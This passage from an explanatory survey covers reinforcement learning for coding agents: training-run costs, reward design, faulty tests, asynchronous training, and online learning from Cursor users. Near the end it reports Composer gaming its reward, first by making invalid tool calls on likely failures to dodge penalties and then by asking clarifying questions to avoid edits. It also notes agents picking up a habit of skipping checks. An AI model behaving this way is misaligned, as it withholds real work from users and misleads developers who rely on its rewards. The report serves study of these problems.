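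The same paper shows that both routes can improve procedures. Its agents carried out chains of actions in an email program, where each step depended on the result of the previous one. A written list of lessons raised a 32-billion-parameter model's success on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. Supervised training on a stronger agent's successful episodes raised an 8-billion-parameter model's success from zero to 40.0%. The models and sources of experience differed, so the figures don't show which method is better.

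A more convincing distinction is between copying past behavior and selecting behavior that earns a reward. The model can immediately copy both facts and ways of working from stored episodes, including bad shortcuts. The agents picked up the habit of skipping checks through context. GRPO reinforces whatever appears more often in the better-scoring attempts, so it can correct a shortcut that lowers the reward, but it needs more attempts. This would explain why database queries first declined and later recovered, and why GRPO added most to the policy that kept failed attempts.

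If so, one of the most useful things to train into the weights may be how to use the context. *From Player to Master* (2026) supports this with a memory model that writes notes between games. Without reinforcement learning, its structured notes were only slightly more useful than the full history of play. Training with GRPO made them much more useful, and training over five games in a row gave steadier gains than training over two. The longer sequences evidently gave the model more practice in keeping good ideas and revising those that later games contradicted.

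Other work trains the model together with its harness, the program that supplies its instructions and tools. In *JoMoHa* (2026), training both scored 97.0%, compared with 89.5% for the model alone and 80.5% for the harness alone. *WHALE* (2026) alternates between updating the weights and searching for a better harness, and finds that whether the weights or the harness limits performance depends on the kind of task.

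## What large training runs and live deployments report

Experiments in household simulations and text adventures are small compared with the training runs that produce commercial coding agents. Developers' reports indicate roughly how many attempts, updates and machines those runs take, but the figures are rarely complete.

### What the runs used

*DeepSWE* (2025) is one of the fuller records of a large training run. Together AI and the Agentica project used only reinforcement learning to train a 32-billion-parameter model to fix software issues. Each attempt earned a reward of 1 if its patch passed a selection of tests and 0 otherwise. The model made eight attempts at each of 64 tasks per training step, so the 200 steps took 102,400 attempts. Its success rate on SWE-bench Verified rose from 23% to 42%. The run used 64 H100 GPUs for six days, or 9,216 GPU-hours, which would cost about $18,000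 at $2 per GPU-hour.

Two runs from late 2026 used far fewer attempts. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained Kimi K2.7 Code, a trillion-parameter model, on 1,700 expert-written tasks from their company, Surge AI. One pass through the tasks took 13,824 attempts. The success rate rose on all six benchmarks they tried, with gains ranging from 4.7 percentage points on the largest to 20 on the smallest, where the gain equals four more tasks solved out of 20.

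Mehta and colleagues set the reward to the fraction of requested checks that passed, or to zero if the agent broke an existing feature. Partial credit suited this model because many of its failures were near misses. On a benchmark that asks for new features, the untrained model's median failed attempt passed 86% of the target tests. A pass-or-fail reward would have scored such an attempt the same as an empty patch. The paper reports no matching run with a pass-or-fail reward, so it is unknown how much partial credit reduced the training needed.

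In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model with GRPO on 512 tasks from the public SWE-Gym collection. Each run used 10,240 attempts. Over three runs, 38% of the groups had uniform scores, almost the same share as Zhai and Wang found on household tasks.

Fewer details are available for other runs. *SWE-Universe* (2026) describes training with episodes of up to 200 turns, and *SWE-Master* (2026) describes reinforcement learning after supervised training. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) used batches of 16 tasks with 64 attempts at each. Cursor and Cognition, two companies that sell coding agents, started from open-weight Kimi models and describe their methods in the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) and Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026). In the table, a dash marks a missing figure.

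| Run | Starting model | Tasks | Attempts per task in a step | Steps | Longest episode | Computation | Success rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Together AI | Qwen3-32B | 4,500 | 8 | 200 | 20 minutes | 9,216 GPU-hours | 23 → 42% (SWE-bench Verified) |
| Mehta and colleagues | Kimi K2.7 Code | 1,700 | 8 | 108, with two updates each | 262,144 tokens | 64 GPUs, time — | 60.1 → 64.8% (SWE-Bench Pro) |
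| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3.5-9B | 512 | 8 | 80 | — | — | — |
| *SWE-Universe* | Qwen3-30B-A3B | — | — | — | 200 turns, 128K tokens | — | 32 → 42% (SWE-bench Multilingual) |
| *SWE-Master* | A 32B model after supervised training | — | — | — | — | — | 57.8 → 61.4% (SWE-bench Verified) |
| *Nemotron-Cascade 2* | — | — | 64 | — | — | — | — |
| *Composer 2 Technical Report* | Kimi K2.5 | — | — | — | — | — | 36.0 → 61.3% (CursorBench) |
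| Cognition | Kimi K3 | — | — | — | — | — | 44.2 → 50.0% (FrontierCode) |

All eight runs trained coding agents, so the table is no guide to the cost of training web agents.

### How far to trust the gains

Composer 2's 25-point gain, the largest in the table, includes the effects of Cursor's continued pretraining on code and a short supervised phase, both of which came before reinforcement learning. The gain was also measured on CursorBench, the company's own test. On the public SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2 scored 73.7%. Its starting model scored 65.1% when Cursor ran the test and 73.0% according to its developer, so the improvement is either 8.6 points or 0.7.

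Baselines are just as uncertain elsewhere. Mehta and colleagues report a rise of 14.6 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1, from a published baseline of 67.4%. Pan, Baronio and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-1.7*, Cognition's account of an earlier model, list the same starting model at 72.7%, which would cut the rise to 9.3 points. Differences in the program that connects a model to its tools can easily account for the 5.3-point gap between the two baselines.

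A higher success rate on single attempts can also overstate what an agent has learned. With eight attempts per task to choose from, the SWE-Master model scored 70.2% before reinforcement learning and 70.8% after it, so training had mostly made the model more reliable at tasks it could already do. By contrast, Cursor found that Composer 2's best result over several attempts improved along with its average.

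Companies also choose which runs to describe, and Together AI is unusual in listing failures. When it started training from models fine-tuned on episodes from Claude, performance did not improve after 100 iterations. Training on two other task collections, one of them SWE-Gym, helped little, and often every attempt at a task failed.

Zhang and colleagues offer a possible reason for the trouble with SWE-Gym. Their 9-billion-parameter model failed all eight attempts at 54% of the tasks in their pool. They had two AI systems examine the tests, and counted a test as faulty only if it rejected a reasonable alternative fix when run. In a sample of 512 tasks, 74% of the never-solved ones had a faulty test, compared with 20% of those the model sometimes solved. One such test relied on a private function that the bug report never mentioned. Success therefore seems rare partly because some tests reject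 valid fixes, a problem that more attempts won't solve.

They then trained on original and audited tasks, matching the two sets in number and difficulty and using three random seeds for each. Training on the audited tasks gave scores 2.4 and 2.7 points higher on two benchmarks. This is one of the few controlled comparisons at this scale, and it indicates that the gain came from more accurate rewards. Dropping the never-solved tasks brought no such gain, because those tasks had hardly affected the weights. Nemotron-Cascade 2 discards 90% of such tasks, which saves computation but leaves faulty tests in place on tasks the model sometimes solves.

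Rewarding incorrect patches did less measurable harm than failing to reward correct ones. About a quarter of the patches that passed the tests were wrong. Zhang and colleagues added tests that caught a quarter of those, but final scores did not change detectably.

### Where the time goes

Together AI's run took six days for 200 steps, or about 43 minutes a step. Each attempt could run for at most 20 minutes and its final tests for five. The remaining time was left for everything else, including computing the gradient. Even starting the environments was difficult, because each step needed 512 isolated containers at once, and the load from parallel experiments crashed the software that ran the containers.

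Generating episodes usually takes the most time, and much of that time is spent waiting for the slowest episodes. Suppose each step generates 128 episodes, and each takes ten minutes except for 2% that take an hour. About 92% of steps (1 − 0.98¹²⁸) will then include at least one slow episode and last an hour, although the average episode takes only 11 minutes. GRPO can't compute an advantage until every episode in a group has a score, so one slow episode also delays the other seven in its group of eight.

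*RollArt* (2025), which describes a training system for agents, measures the speedup from removing each wait. Scoring attempts and running their environments in the background, partly on outside servers, raised the amount of data processed per hour by a factor of 1.40 to 2.40, so those waits had taken up roughly 29% to 58% of the time. Generating new episodes during the weight update raised it by a further factor of 1.31 to 1.47. With other changes to scheduling and hardware, the full system processed 2.65 to 4.58 times as much data per hour as the original.

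After each training step, Cursor sends only the changes in the weights to the machines that generate episodes. Sending the full weights could be slow, because a trillion-parameter model takes up hundreds of gigabytes and those machines may be on another continent. Reinforcement learning changes the weights so little that the differences compress to a few gigabytes, and training continues during the transfer.

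### Asynchronous training and stale data

In synchronous training, the trainer waits for episodes to finish, and the machines that generate them wait for the new weights. Asynchronous training keeps both running by having some machines generate episodes continuously while others update the weights from whichever episodes have finished. However, the updates then use episodes from older versions of the model, so the policy-gradient formula is no longer exact.

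*Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) divides an episode's age into the versions it gains during generation and those it gains while waiting to enter training. An episode that begins under version 100 of the weights, finishes at version 104 and enters training at version 106 has gained four versions during generation and two while waiting. Better scheduling can shorten the wait, but long episodes still age during generation. With an update every five minutes, an hour-long episode is 12 versions old when it finishes. A strict age limit would then discard the longest episodes, which took the most computation to generate.

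Training can tolerate some staleness. To train R1-Zero, the experimental model in DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), researchers generated 8,192 answers at a time and spread them over 16 updates. The last of those updates used answers from weights 15 updates old, and the model still improved greatly. Allowing more staleness can increase the data processed per hour, but it does not guarantee faster learning. In RollArt, raising the staleness limit from 1 to 2 made the model improve faster at first but take slightly longer to reach high scores.

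*DORA* (2026) describes two common ways of dealing with slow episodes. One starts more attempts than necessary and abandons the rest once enough have finished, which wastes work and can favor tasks that end quickly. The other pauses each episode when new weights arrive, then resumes it with those weights. Cursor does something similar with Composer 2, so the later parts of an episode come from newer weights than the beginning. DORA instead keeps several versions of the model running at once.

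Short episodes finish first, so the first updates in a training run would use mostly short episodes, and the model could learn a false connection between length and reward. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes avoiding this by generating several batches' worth of episodes before the first update. It also describes removing attempts that failed because a container crashed, since these would penalize the agent for sound work.

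The software that generates an episode and the software that trains on it can assign different probabilities to the same token, even with identical weights. Many large models send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks, and a tiny rounding difference can change which ones are chosen. Cursor records the choices made during generation and repeats most of them during training. It also found that a faster, less exact form of division in one number format made training collapse after about a hundred steps. Pan and colleagues dealt with similar mismatches, and with strong models that stopped exploring within a few hundred steps.

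### Longer episodes and fewer scores

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is a well-documented case of episodes lengthening during training. It answered mathematics, coding and logic questions without tools, and received a score for each answer's correctness and format. Training used 512 answers per update for 10,400 updates, or about 5.3 million answers. It took 198 hours on 512 GPUs and cost an estimated $202,000. Accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

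Over the first 8,000 updates, the average answer grew roughly linearly from about 500 tokens to about 9,000, so scored answers per million tokens fell from 2,000 to 111. If growth was exactly linear, the second half of those updates used 72% of the tokens but supplied only half of the scores. Ord's estimate of 100 bits per million tokens for R1 therefore applies only to a late stage of training.

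The model increasingly used the extra tokens to check its work and try other approaches, and its accuracy jumped when DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length after 8,200 updates. Each score took more tokens to obtain, but the model was solving harder problems.

Training can also shorten episodes. The median for Mehta and colleagues' model fell from 150 steps to 98 on one benchmark. Cognition subtracts a cost penalty from the reward, and Cursor penalizes length most steeply on short tasks. Such penalties reduce computation during training and save users money.

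Because episodes are long, Cursor also trains its agent with feedback on individual turns. *Introducing Composer 2.5* gives the example of an agent that calls a nonexistent tool, gets an error and then makes hundreds of valid calls, so the mistake barely affects the final reward. Cursor applies the idea behind SDPO to that turn alone, using a short hint such as a list of the available tools, and keeps the outcome reward for the whole episode. Composer 2.5 also trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2, so its higher scores don't show how much the hints helped.

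### Learning from live users

Cursor also trains on the behavior of its customers. Its Tab feature predicts a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept with a keypress. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing a suggestion earns on average

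0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when it has more than a 25% chance of acceptance.

Tab handles over 400 million requests a day. Releasing a new version and collecting data for the next update takes 1.5 to 2 hours, during which 25 to 33 million requests arrive on average. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the number of requests stayed the same, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and had fewer bad ones to dismiss.

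A programmer may reject a good suggestion because of a change of plan, but over millions of requests this noise largely averages out. Credit assignment is also easy, since each suggestion gets its own response within moments. Tab shows that a policy gradient can work with noisy rewards when there are enough of them, but it provides little evidence about rewards that arrive after 40 turns.

The company's coding agent, Composer, is a closer match. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours that collects billions of tokens of user interactions, turns users' responses into rewards, updates the weights and tests the result before release. At 131,000 tokens per episode, the average in the coding setup that Zhang's survey cites, each billion tokens would be about 7,600 episodes. Most of Composer's interactions are probably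 shorter, which would make the number higher. Even with this much data, Jackson and colleagues call the objective noisy and say that progress requires large batches.

In a test on live users, the trained version of Composer 1.5 made edits that survived in the code 2.28% more often than those of a comparison version. It also drew 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages and responded 10.3% faster. This is better evidence than most of the benchmark gains because it comes from a live comparison. The test does not show whether rewriting the agent's instructions from the same interactions would have done as well.

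Averaging over many examples cancels random errors in a reward but not systematic ones. Cursor at first discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so its Composer model learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided the penalty. Later, Composer began asking clarifying questions to avoid risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. The rate of editing fell sharply until Cursor changed the reward. With more users, the model would only have learned these behaviors faster.

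A single user would need many months to supply enough data even to confirm a gain this small. If edits survive half the time and training raises that by a relative 2.28%, to 51.14%, each version of the model would need about 15,400 edits for the difference to be two standard errors above zero. At 50 edits a day, one user would need about 20 months to test both versions. Producing the improvement with the same method would presumably take even more data.

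Rare and lengthy tasks pose a similar problem. Composer now receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, but Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work for hours between rounds of feedback. Each round would be more informative because it would apply to a finished piece of work, but there would be fewer rounds. Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for particular organizations, and a large organization might generate enough interactions to train one. For a single user, CLaaS is a more realistic approach because it uses each piece of feedback repeatedly.
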